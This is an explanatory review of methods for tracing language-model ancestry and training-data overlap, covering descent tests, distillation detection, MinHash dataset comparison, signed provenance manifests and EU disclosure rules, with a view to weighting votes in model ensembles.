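Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution defines two models as related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights. Further training, compression, copying, merging and distillation all count as derivation. Models are not related merely because they share training data or are different sizes in the same series. Under this definition, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B are unrelated because Meta trained each from scratch.

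This suits licence disputes, where a false accusation is damaging, and Cisco's policy is to call a pair unrelated when the evidence is ambiguous. But a test for inherited weights is too narrow for voting, because two sizes of one model that learned from the same text may well make the same mistakes, even though neither inherited weights from the other.

### Testing for descent with prompts alone

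Users can reach many models only through an online service that returns text. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that works under these conditions:

1. Choose random short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model continues it with "be".
2. Give the prompts to the suspected parent and the suspected descendant, and record the first token of each answer.
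3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two models gave the same token.
4. Do the same for the suspected descendant and each of several control models, which should have similar abilities to the suspected parent but not be ancestors.
5. For each control, test whether the suspected parent's match rate is higher by more than chance would explain.

The test finds descent only if the suspected descendant matches its suspected parent more often than it matches any control. Suppose it matches the suspected parent on 45% of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 40%. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 20,000 tries. With only 300 prompts, it would occur about 11% of the time, so the test would be inconclusive.

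Making many comparisons raises the risk of a false result, so Nikolić and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten controls, the clearest comparison must have at most a 0.5% probability of arising by chance (5% divided by 10), the next at most 5% divided by 9, and so on up to 5% for the weakest. This keeps the overall risk of a false result to 5%. When nobody suspects a particular parent, the test compares the candidate with the highest match rate with all the others.

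Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on two collections with over 600 models in total, ranging from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the real cases of descent (recall), and 90–95% of the cases it reported were real (precision).

These results depend heavily on the controls. With four controls picked at random, precision was 55% on the first collection and under 10% on the second, which included specialized models for fields such as medicine and programming. Two unrelated programming models may match each other more often than either matches a general-purpose model, so general-purpose controls can make one look like a descendant of the other.

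The 5% limit accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for unrelated models that really are similar, for instance because they learned from the same data. More prompts can make this problem worse, because the test then detects smaller similarities. On the second collection, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 68% to 77% but lowered precision from 94% to 92%.

### Questions that the parent gets wrong

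Changing the format of the prompts can also hide a relationship. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) applied the test from Nikolić and colleagues to 770 pairs drawn from 56 models. When every model received plain text, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated pair 98.8% of the time. When each model received prompts in its recommended format, which for many was a chat format, the figure fell to 55.6%, barely better than guessing.

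Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions and relies on shared mistakes being stronger evidence of a connection than shared correct answers, a principle also used to detect copying between websites. It starts with 3,000 questions and keeps only those where the suspected parent gives the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options and prefers it by a clear margin, while an unrelated model answers differently. The 40 best questions become the fingerprint, and the score is how often the suspected descendant gives the same wrong answers.

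Zhang and colleagues define a decision region as the set of questions to which a model gives a particular answer, and they treat the score as a measure of how much of the parent's regions a descendant has inherited. In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched its parent's answers on 32 of 40 random questions and 39 of 40 selected ones. Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same developer but doesn't descend from Qwen-2.5-7B, matched on 21 of the random questions and 10 of the selected ones.

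With the recommended formats, related pairs scored higher than unrelated pairs 96.7% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related ones. Stemma needs the parent's logits to choose the questions, but it needs only text from the suspected descendant. A provider who knew which questions to expect could change the model's answers to avoid detection.

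Stemma counts shared mistakes, which is close to what matters for voting. But it looks for questions on which the parent makes unusual mistakes, so a match on 39 out of 40 does not mean the two models' errors are almost perfectly correlated on ordinary questions.

### Several ancestors and whole family trees

A model can have several ancestors, for example when one developer fine-tunes another's fine-tuned model. Testing every possible ancestor separately produces many false alarms. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing 50 unrelated candidates gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm.

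In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) test the candidates together. Their method checks whether the closest candidate is significantly closer to the model than expected if all the candidates were equally close. If so, it moves that candidate to a list of possible ancestors and repeats the check on the rest until no candidate passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 names on average.

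The method comes with a proof that the list will include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time, or at another rate the user chooses, but the proof applies only as the number of prompts becomes very large. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts per model, and some experiments with fewer prompts fell short of the target.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) draw whole family trees of models. They adapt methods that biologists use to reconstruct ancestry from genes, but compare the models' outputs instead. The trees reproduced known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models fairly well. The method resembles the clustering of climate models by output and has the same weakness, because models can be close together on the tree without a common ancestor.

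Distances in PhyloLM also predicted the models' scores on standard benchmarks. This makes them useful for estimating a model's ability with little compute, but it also suggests that they partly reflect how capable the models are, so discounting votes based on them could penalize good models.

### Reading ancestry from the weights

Open-weight models allow more exact tests because their developers publish the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the hidden units within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and training from a random start is equally likely to produce either order. If two models were trained from separate random starts, the 17th unit in one should not especially resemble the 17th unit in the other. Further training changes the units but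 doesn't rearrange them, so a descendant's 17th unit usually still resembles its parent's.

The simplest version of the test measures how similar two models' weights are, then shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of giving the highest similarity. This probability is exact, whatever data the models learned from. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units tend to be in the same positions. It can produce far smaller probabilities without thousands of shuffles.

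Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, a descendant with 750 billion tokens of further training. Comparing outputs was less reliable. By one common measure, Llama 2's outputs were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta had trained separately, than to those of its own descendant, CodeLlama.

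Someone could defeat the basic test by shuffling a descendant's units before releasing it. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test to handle this. It pairs the two models' units twice, using two sets of weights that a shuffle has to rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the pairings agree. Its probabilities aren't provably exact, but they behaved as expected on 141 pairs of independent models. The test can also compare individual layers, and the researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

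In these tests, "independent" means only that the two models started from separate random weights. The researchers trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and the tests correctly classified them as independent. Two such models may still make the same mistakes, so anyone combining their answers should check for this before counting them as two independent votes.

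Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, try to detect this looser kind of relationship. They distinguish models with independent origins, models from the same series but of different sizes, and models that share a base. For each layer, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which measures the overall size of its weights. They compare how this figure changes from layer to layer in the two models. On more than 110 pairs, this method separated the three groups better than earlier weight-based methods, which often failed to distinguish models in the same series from independent ones.

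Exact tests are also possible without the weights, but they need other private information. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the suspected parent's training data. Models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on, and a descendant can inherit this pattern. The parent's developer knows the order and can run the test, but an outsider can't unless the developer discloses at least part of it. The tests also require either collecting a lot of text from the suspected descendant or training additional models.

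### Merged models

Developers sometimes merge several models by combining their weights into one model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) estimates how much each parent model contributed by sampling weights at the same positions in every model. If a merged model is 60% one parent and 40% another, each sampled weight mixes the parents' corresponding weights in roughly those proportions, so a regression can recover them.

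The maker of one merged model, Monarch-7B, published its parents' proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated them as 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The tool still labelled the case ambiguous, because two of the parents were very similar and the merging method had added noise. The user must also supply a list of possible parents, and the estimated proportions can be misleading if the list omits a true parent.

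The tool made no errors in a separate test of whether it could find a model's parent, but the test's 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs are too few to show that errors are rare. A merged model has more than one parent, so a list with one parent per model can be wrong for voting purposes even if every name on it is correct. This matters less when all the parents descend from the same base, as Monarch's do, because a list of original ancestors would still put the merged model in the right family.

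### Distillation

Distillation is harder to detect because the student learns from the teacher's text and inherits none of its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no test of weights can find it. The evidence has to come from what the student writes or from how well it predicts the teacher's writing.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, looked for such traces in summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but students imitated their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives. A student could copy these patterns without copying its teacher's factual errors, so a stylistic trace doesn't show how far to discount a vote.

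Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the student with an earlier version of itself. They measure how badly each version predicts a possible teacher's text, using the average error per token, and calculate the improvement:

Score = earlier version's prediction error − student's prediction error

The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. Suppose the student's error falls from 1.1 to 0.8 on teacher A's text and from 0.6 to 0.5 on teacher B's. The student predicts B's text better, but its error on A's text fell more, so A is the more likely teacher. Without the earlier version, the method could mistake text that is easy to predict for text the student learned from.

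Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that did better than the models they started from. For these 19, the score picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough. They then tested seven publicly released students of DeepSeek-R1 against ten possible teachers and identified R1 for all seven. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, they identified it for none. This is a serious limitation, because many closed models hide their reasoning or show only a summary.

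Picking the best candidate is also easier than deciding whether any candidate is the teacher. To make that decision, Rawat and colleagues required the top score to exceed the second by a set margin. When they chose the margin using other students of the same teachers, 83% of decisions on their own models were correct, but accuracy fell to 61% when the teacher was new. The experiments covered only students with a single teacher, whereas developers may use several at different stages.

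The method also needs the student's logits and a suitable earlier version, so outsiders can't use it on most closed models. But it can suggest relationships that family labels don't show. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, for example, scored highest with DeepSeek-R1, which came out between QwQ's preview version and its full release. Rawat and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from one another.

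### From descent to voting weights

A tester can use these results to correct a list of families before applying a rule such as one vote per family. Even a small error rate matters, because an ensemble contains many pairs. Bugaud's 17 models form 136 pairs, so if all the models were unrelated, a test that wrongly linked 1% of pairs would produce about 1.4 false links on average. A single false link between two large families could merge them, leaving them with one vote instead of two.

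The strength of the evidence for descent doesn't measure how much to discount a vote. Vicuna 1.5, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and Llemma, which had 750 billion tokens of further training, both had test probabilities too small for the computer to represent, but their errors could overlap with Llama 2's to very different degrees. Measuring that overlap requires giving the models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

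Outsiders cannot examine the weights of closed models for common ancestry, so they can compare only outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel, are both closed. An output test could show that they behave alike without revealing whether they share a teacher model, were trained on similar data or are misled by the same questions.

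## Measuring how much training data two models share

Two models that started from separate random weights may still have learned from the same text, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. When both datasets are available, anyone can measure their overlap with methods that developers already use to remove duplicate documents.

### From documents to signatures

The headlines "The company reported record profits on Tuesday" and "The company reported record profits on Wednesday" can each be cut into five overlapping runs of three words, called shingles. The headlines share four shingles and contain six distinct ones between them. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two combined, is 4/6, or 67%.

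Web datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to compare every pair in full. MinHash speeds this up by replacing each document with a short list of numbers:

1. Cut the document into shingles.
2. Apply a hash function, which turns each shingle into a random-looking number but always gives the same number for the same shingle. Keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat with many different hash functions. The list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.
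4. Compare two signatures position by position. The share of positions that match is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

This works because every shingle in the two documents has the same chance of getting the smallest number. If the shingle with the smallest number is in both documents, both signatures record that number. Otherwise, they record different numbers. For the two headlines, the signatures would match in about four positions out of six.

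In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) applied this method to public web datasets in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They used five-character shingles and 112 hash functions, and counted two documents as near-duplicates if their estimated similarity was above 80%. At that level, an estimate from 112 numbers is typically off by about 4 percentage points. To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, they split each signature into 14 bands of eight numbers and compared only documents that matched on at least one whole band. A pair with 80% similarity has a 92% chance of being compared, while a pair with 50% similarity has a 5% chance.

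The datasets overlapped heavily. Removing near-duplicates shrank the combined Arabic datasets by 41%, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion. The Turkish datasets shrank by 45% and the Hindi datasets by 42%.

Grouping the near-duplicates can introduce errors. If document A resembles B and B resembles C, the usual method groups all three, even if A and C have little in common. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) collected text for a Tamil language model and found that standard wording shared by many news sites had linked unrelated articles into a single group of 259,644 documents. In large groups, they therefore removed a document only if it directly matched part of a better document's signature.

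### Jaccard similarity and containment

Jaccard similarity can be misleading when one dataset is much bigger than the other. Suppose a set of 100 items and a set of 1,000 items have 58 items in common. Together they contain 1,042 different items, so their Jaccard similarity is 58/1,042, or 5.6%. Yet 58% of the smaller set is also in the larger one. This percentage, the number of shared items divided by the size of one set, is called containment. It depends on which set is used as the divisor, since only 5.8% of the larger set is in the smaller one.

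Kumaresan and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the Tamil parts of C4 and CulturaX, two public collections of web text:

| | Example | Tamil text in C4 and CulturaX |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the smaller set | 100 items | 0.35 billion tokens |
| Size of the larger set | 1,000 items | 2.92 billion tokens |
| Share of the smaller set found in the larger | 58% | 58% |
| Share of the larger set found in the smaller | 5.8% | 7% |
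| Jaccard similarity | 5.6% | About 7% |

The last Tamil figure is a rough calculation from the other four. The two containment figures are consistent, because 58% of 0.35 billion and 7% of 2.92 billion are both about 0.2 billion tokens.

Containment describes the overlap between the Tamil text in C4 and CulturaX more accurately than Jaccard similarity does. More than half of the Tamil text used to train a model on C4 would also be in the CulturaX model's training data, while about 93% of the CulturaX model's Tamil text would be missing from C4. Jaccard similarity can't express this difference because it is a single score, and its low value here would suggest that the two models could contribute nearly independent votes.

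Both measures also count each document once, although developers repeat some sources during training. Kumaresan and colleagues used their curated Tamil sources four times and most of their web crawls about twice. Near the end of training, they changed the mixture, raising one web dataset from 9.2% of the tokens to 25.8%. Two models could therefore be trained on the same list of documents in very different proportions. A better measure would weight each document by how often it was used to train each model.

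### When datasets agree about a document

Alrashed and Orabona use overlap between datasets to select training documents. They treat each dataset's filtering process as an independent vote on quality and keep the documents that at least two datasets include. A model trained on the Arabic documents selected this way scored 0.161 on their tests, compared with 0.154 for a model trained on the best single dataset.

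The votes are not fully independent. CulturaX merged two earlier collections, mC4 (the multilingual version of C4) and OSCAR, so a document in both C4 and CulturaX may have passed one team's filter and then been inherited by the other. C4 and CulturaX share more than 9 billion tokens of Arabic. Selecting documents by these votes can still improve quality, as the test scores suggest, but the number of datasets containing a document overstates how many teams separately chose it.

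### Why exact matching finds too little

The simplest way to compare datasets is to hash each whole document and count the hashes they share. This is fast, but changing a single space gives a document a different hash.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten large datasets in this way in *What's In My Big Data?*. C4 and the English part of mC4 both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so they expected mC4 to contain most of C4. All of C4 would have made up about 9% of the English part of mC4. They found only roughly 1.6 million of C4's 365 million documents there, which made up 0.04%. They suspect that the two datasets formatted the same pages differently.

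Exact matching found no shared documents between two collections of scientific papers, S2ORC and peS2o, although peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC. The cleaning had changed the documents' format. Exact matching did work where one dataset had copied another's documents intact, and it traced half of the unique documents in a collection called RedPajama to C4.

Near-duplicate detection can greatly change an estimate. Kumaresan and colleagues first estimated, using exact matching, that their sources held about 45 billion tokens of Tamil, excluding machine translations. Detecting near-duplicates with MinHash reduced this to 18.6 billion, and discounting individual sentences already in other sources reduced it to 15.9 billion.

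Different methods can also give different results without either being clearly wrong. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) compared text from German university websites with FineWeb2, a general web dataset. Of the German-language web pages, 6.2% had an address that also appeared in FineWeb2, but 11.3% had a possible near-duplicate there. The higher figure can include the same text at different addresses. It can also include some false matches, because the paper counted candidate pairs without checking each one. For PDF files, which were compared with a separate PDF dataset, more matched by address (16.9%) than by text (15.6%), possibly because two programs can extract different text from the same PDF.

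### Comparing datasets without releasing them

MinHash can also summarize a whole dataset, which lets two owners compare their data without exchanging it. *Datasig*, a tool that the security company Trail of Bits released in 2025, hashes every item in a dataset and then computes a MinHash signature of 400 numbers that serves as the dataset's fingerprint. Comparing two fingerprints gives an estimate of how similar the datasets are, with an expected error of about 5 percentage points, according to the company.

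Trail of Bits tested the tool on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The full training set and half of it had a true Jaccard similarity of 50%, which the fingerprints estimated as 52.5%. The 10,000 test images and the whole collection of 70,000 had a true similarity of only 14.3%, even though the collection contained every test image.

Publishing the size of each dataset along with its fingerprint would largely solve this problem. If two datasets have sizes a and b and Jaccard similarity J, the number of items they share is:

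Shared items = J × (a + b) / (1 + J)

In the MNIST comparison, the fingerprints gave an estimate of 13% for J. The formula turns this into about 9,200 shared images, or 92% of the test set, which is close to the true 100%.

A short fingerprint can miss a small dataset inside a very large one. If all 10,000 items in one dataset also appear in another dataset of 10 million, the Jaccard similarity of the two is 0.1%. Their fingerprints, at 400 numbers each, would then have no number in common about two-thirds of the time, so the datasets would look unrelated. Datasig also matches only identical items, so it has the same weakness as exact matching of documents.

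An earlier approach, *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023), records individual passages instead of summarizing the whole dataset. It uses a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions convert each passage into positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to one. To look up a passage later, a user checks the bits at its positions. If any bit is still zero, the passage was never recorded. If all of them are one, it probably was, with a false match about once in a thousand lookups.

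"Data Portraits" describes a compact record of the Pile, a large public training dataset. The record is a Bloom filter, which can check whether a string was in the data, and it was built from strings of 50 characters. It takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the Pile. Another developer could check every passage of a second dataset against the filter and count the matches to estimate how much of that dataset the Pile contains. The filter stores no text, although someone who guesses a passage can use it to confirm that the passage is in the Pile. It can't detect reworded passages.

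Both tools depend on the owner's honesty. A fingerprint doesn't prove that its owner computed it from the data that actually trained the model.

### Does more shared data make models more alike?

For *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on datasets with a controlled overlap of 0% to 100%. They kept dataset size, task and architecture the same within each comparison. The models were image classifiers, models that compress and reconstruct images, and language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple children's stories. They repeated each image experiment with 10 random starts and each text experiment with six.

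Centered kernel alignment measures how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Researchers run both models on those inputs and record how similar each model's internal representations are for every pair of inputs. They then compare the two resulting tables. A score of 1 means that the models arrange the inputs in the same way.

For almost all the models, similarity rose steadily with the share of training data they had in common, both on material like the training data and on unfamiliar material. A few of the models that reconstruct images were exceptions, which the researchers attribute to the models' small size.

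Greater overlap between two models' tasks also made the models more alike, even when they trained on identical images. The researchers made a dataset of images that each contained a shape, a digit and a colour, then varied how much the two models' labels overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one model learned to name shapes and the other learned to name digits. At the highest, both learned to name all three features.

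In a third set of experiments, the researchers varied how many whole categories or text collections the two models shared, so task and data overlap changed together. They summarized all three sets with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score, with zero meaning not at all.

| What the two models had in common | Mutual information with similarity |
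|---|---|
| Data | 0.360 |
| Task | 0.566 |
| Data and task together | 0.747 |

Mutual information measures how predictable the relationship is, not how large the effect is, so these figures don't show that sharing a task matters one and a half times as much as sharing data. The task figure also comes only from image classifiers, while the other two include language models.

The main limitation for voting is that Li and colleagues measured how similar the models were internally, not whether they made the same errors. Two models can represent inputs in similar ways and still answer difficult questions differently. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the two in each pair always had the same architecture.

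### Different documents from the same source

Two datasets can share no documents and still teach models much the same things. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 310-million-parameter language models to find out whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English. They ran each comparison between bilingual and English-only models twice, once with both models trained on the same English documents and once with them trained on different documents from the same source.

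To compare two models, the researchers aligned their representations using 3,000 common English words. They then checked where 1,000 other concepts fell on 50 scales, such as red to white. The figures below are the median differences between bilingual and English-only models, after subtracting the average difference between English-only models with different random starts.

| What the researchers kept equal | Same English documents | Different English documents |
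|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

One of the differences is slightly larger in the last column and the other is smaller, and the direction also varied from language to language. Both should be clearly larger there if training on the same documents made models much more alike. They aren't, possibly because two large samples from one source contain nearly the same word associations, so it matters little which sample a model is trained on. In that case, zero measured overlap would be poor evidence of independence. However, Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the models made the same mistakes.

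### From shared data to shared errors

The closest evidence on errors comes from a study of fairness. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) asked whether different automated systems tend to fail the same people, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. They divided the rate at which all the systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently.

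If two systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, they would be expected to both fail the same person 1% of the time. If they do so 3% of the time, the ratio of observed to expected joint failures is 3, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.22.

On three datasets used in fairness research, systems trained on the same data generally had more joint failures. Sharing a pre-trained model had mixed effects that depended strongly on how developers adapted it. The first result supports the idea that shared training data leads to shared errors, but those experiments did not involve large language models answering factual questions.

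Searches of papers published since 2025 found no study that measured how much training text language models share and compared it with how often they make the same mistakes. Spiro lists overlapping training data first among the possible reasons why three commercial models made such similar forecasting errors, but could not test this because the developers have not released their data. Researchers could test it directly by training pairs of small models with a controlled overlap, as Li and colleagues did, and then counting the errors each pair shares on questions with known answers. Until someone does this, no measurements show how to convert a figure such as 58% containment into a discount on a vote.

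### When the training data is secret

Most developers of commercial models don't release their training data, so outsiders have to infer it from the model. A membership test tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text or dataset. Many of these tests use the model's outputs, for instance by checking whether it predicts a text unusually well.

Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, look at the weights instead. Their method relies on accidental patterns in a dataset, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in sentences labelled "angry":

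1. Train a reference model on the dataset in question and nothing else, beginning from the same pre-trained weights as the model under investigation.
2. In each model, measure how strongly every keyword is associated with every label.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two models' lists of associations. A high correlation suggests that the dataset was part of the other model's training data.

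The researchers tested this method on classifiers with only 14 million parameters. For datasets of emotional text, models trained with a given dataset scored higher than models trained without it in 98% of comparisons. The method beat the alternatives by more than 60% on medical text, which the researchers had divided into distinct topics. It was about 3% worse than the best alternative at recognizing datasets of English written by non-native speakers, which had fewer keywords in common.

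The method needs access to the weights, a copy of the suspected dataset and a set of labels that works for all the datasets. Gobeajă and colleagues also warn that a similar or nearly identical dataset can produce a high score. This is a serious fault in a copyright dispute over exactly which dataset a developer used. It matters less for voting, because training on a near-copy probably makes a model redundant in much the same way as training on the original.

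Overlap between public datasets makes any membership test harder to interpret. CulturaX contains near-duplicates of much of C4's Tamil text, so a model trained on CulturaX could appear to have trained on C4 even if its developer never used C4. A negative result is also weak evidence that a dataset wasn't used, since a model may learn from a document without retaining a detectable trace of it.

A tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, can also provide evidence about the data it was built from. Many tokenizers are built by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, so the order of the merges records which pairs were most common. Hayase and colleagues showed in 2024 that this order can be used to estimate the mix of languages and types of text in that data.

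Suppose one pair accounts for 2% of neighbouring pairs in English and 0.5% in code, while another accounts for 1% in English and 3% in code. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, the first must have been more common in the mixture, which is possible only if English made up more than 71% of it. Thousands of such merges can narrow the estimate considerably.

But developers may build a tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model. Kumaresan and colleagues report that Tamil made up 58% of both datasets for their Tamil model, but English was 29% of the tokenizer's sample and only 20% of the training data. Mathematics was 10% of the training data and had no category of its own in the tokenizer's sample. Even an accurate estimate of the training mixture wouldn't show whether two models were trained on the same documents.

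### What text overlap misses

An overall percentage doesn't show which documents two datasets have in common. Two models might share only 7% of their training text, but if that includes the only web pages about a small town, they will probably make the same mistakes about the town. A large overlap, on the other hand, may be mostly website menus and legal notices that don't affect the models' answers.

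Methods based on shingles also miss a claim that is repeated in different words. "Earnings at the firm hit an all-time high this week" shares no three-word shingle with either of the headlines above. If the company had exaggerated its profits, a model trained on this version would learn the same falsehood. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025), which searches two training datasets for passages used in reading experiments, notes that matching sequences of tokens can fail when the wording changes slightly. Comparing passages by meaning would help, but it takes too much computation for datasets of that size. Translation hides a common origin even more completely, because the two versions may have no words in common.

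Synthetic text creates a similar problem. Kumaresan and colleagues used another language model, mostly Google's Gemma 4, to write many of the conversations for later training. If a second developer gave the same teacher model different questions, a text comparison might find almost no overlap between the two sets of conversations, even though both could contain the teacher's mistakes.

A teacher model can pass on a trait to a student model through text that has no apparent connection to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model that had been made to favour owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered these and used them to train another copy of the original model, which then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. The effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different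 base models.

The experiments mainly tested preferences and harmful behaviour, so it is unclear how far factual errors spread this way. If they do, two student models of one teacher could acquire the same error from different lists of numbers, and no comparison of their training data would reveal it. The effect depends on a shared base model, so a model fingerprint would be more likely to identify the risk.

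## Provenance records for models, datasets and claims

Developers can record what they built their models from, so that nobody has to infer it from tests. Provenance records can also cover datasets and single claims. Suppose two models both say that a bridge opened in 1931. Records of the models might show that both developers started from the same published weights. Records of the datasets might show that both contain the same encyclopedia. A record of the claim might show that the date comes from one guidebook, which the encyclopedia copied.

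### Signed manifests

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for recording where photos and videos came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the standard to models and datasets. The record, called a manifest, contains statements about a model and a list of its ingredients, which are the files the developer made it from. Each ingredient has a hash, which changes if anyone alters the file.

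A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If the base model has its own manifest, a reader can follow the chain further back. C2PA also suggests keeping manifests for checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Each manifest would list the previous checkpoint and the training dataset.

Someone weighting votes could compare two such chains. Suppose model A's manifest lists base model X and model B's lists base model Y. If Y's manifest lists X, A and B both descend from X, even though B's own manifest doesn't list it.

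The developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key issued the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the contents are true or complete. A developer who leaves out a teacher model can still produce a valid signature. C2PA describes each entry as a statement by whoever made or changed the file.

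If two developers each remove a few different documents from the same dataset, the hashes of the resulting files won't match. The manifests then show the connection only if both list the original dataset.

A chain of manifests can also lead back to a teacher model. The manifest for an AI system's output can list the model as an ingredient, so a dataset made of such outputs could point to the teacher. But text datasets have no room for an embedded manifest, so the manifest has to go in a separate file, and the chain breaks if someone copies the text without that file.

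C2PA has no guidance yet on how to represent an ensemble, which could confuse a vote count. For example, an adapter is a small add-on that changes a base model's behaviour and can't run without it. C2PA's advice lets a developer describe the adapter and base model as one fine-tuned model or as an ensemble of two. A program that counted the models in a manifest listing an ensemble would find two voters, although the pair gives only one answer.

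### Passing dataset records from model to model

A chain of manifests is useless beyond its first missing link. Max (2025), in *Dataset Identifiers in Machine Learning Model Signature for Lineage Tracing*, proposes storing the dataset records in the model itself, so that every later model inherits the full list:

1. Register each authorized dataset under a unique identifier that includes its size, its number of examples and where it came from.
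2. When saving a checkpoint, add the identifiers of the datasets used to train it.
3. When someone trains a new model from that checkpoint, keep the old identifiers and add those of any new datasets.
4. Compare the size of the training data with the recorded sizes, and refuse to save the checkpoint if they don't match.

If a developer registers 200,000 examples for fine-tuning but the training run reads 250,000, the last step blocks the save. A check on size alone would not detect if one dataset were swapped for another of the same size.

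With these lists, a user could estimate how much data two models share. Suppose dataset A has 600 billion tokens. One model's list has A and 400 billion tokens of other data, and another's has A and 2,400 billion tokens of other data. If the other datasets don't overlap and both developers used every document once, A makes up 60% of the first model's training data and 20% of the second's.

Max calls these identifiers fingerprints, but they come from a register, whereas a MinHash signature is computed from the dataset's content. Two overlapping datasets registered separately would therefore look unrelated. Adding a MinHash signature to each entry would largely solve this. The register also works only for developers who use it, so it is better suited to use within a single company than to comparisons between competitors.

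### AI bills of materials

Software suppliers often provide a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, so that customers can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. Cisco suggests that it should record base checkpoints, how the developer derived the model from them, major datasets, the models that generated synthetic data, and any teacher or reward models. (A reward model scores another model's answers during training.)

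A provenance record needs more than a field for the base model. NVIDIA's catalogue page *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the model as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA", while its *Model Overview* for the same model includes the words "Improved using Qwen". Both can be true if NVIDIA began with its own weights and used a Qwen model later, for instance to generate training text. A bill of materials that recorded only the starting weights would omit Qwen.

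The phrase "Improved using Qwen" doesn't specify which Qwen model was used or how much of the training depended on it, so a user can't set a discount from it. But it is a reason to check whether Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen models make the same mistakes.

### What the law requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the details. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for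 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

Two parts of the template cover model lineage. A provider that has modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name the original model. A provider that trained a model on synthetic data must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data. The Commission mentions distillation as something the public may want to know about.

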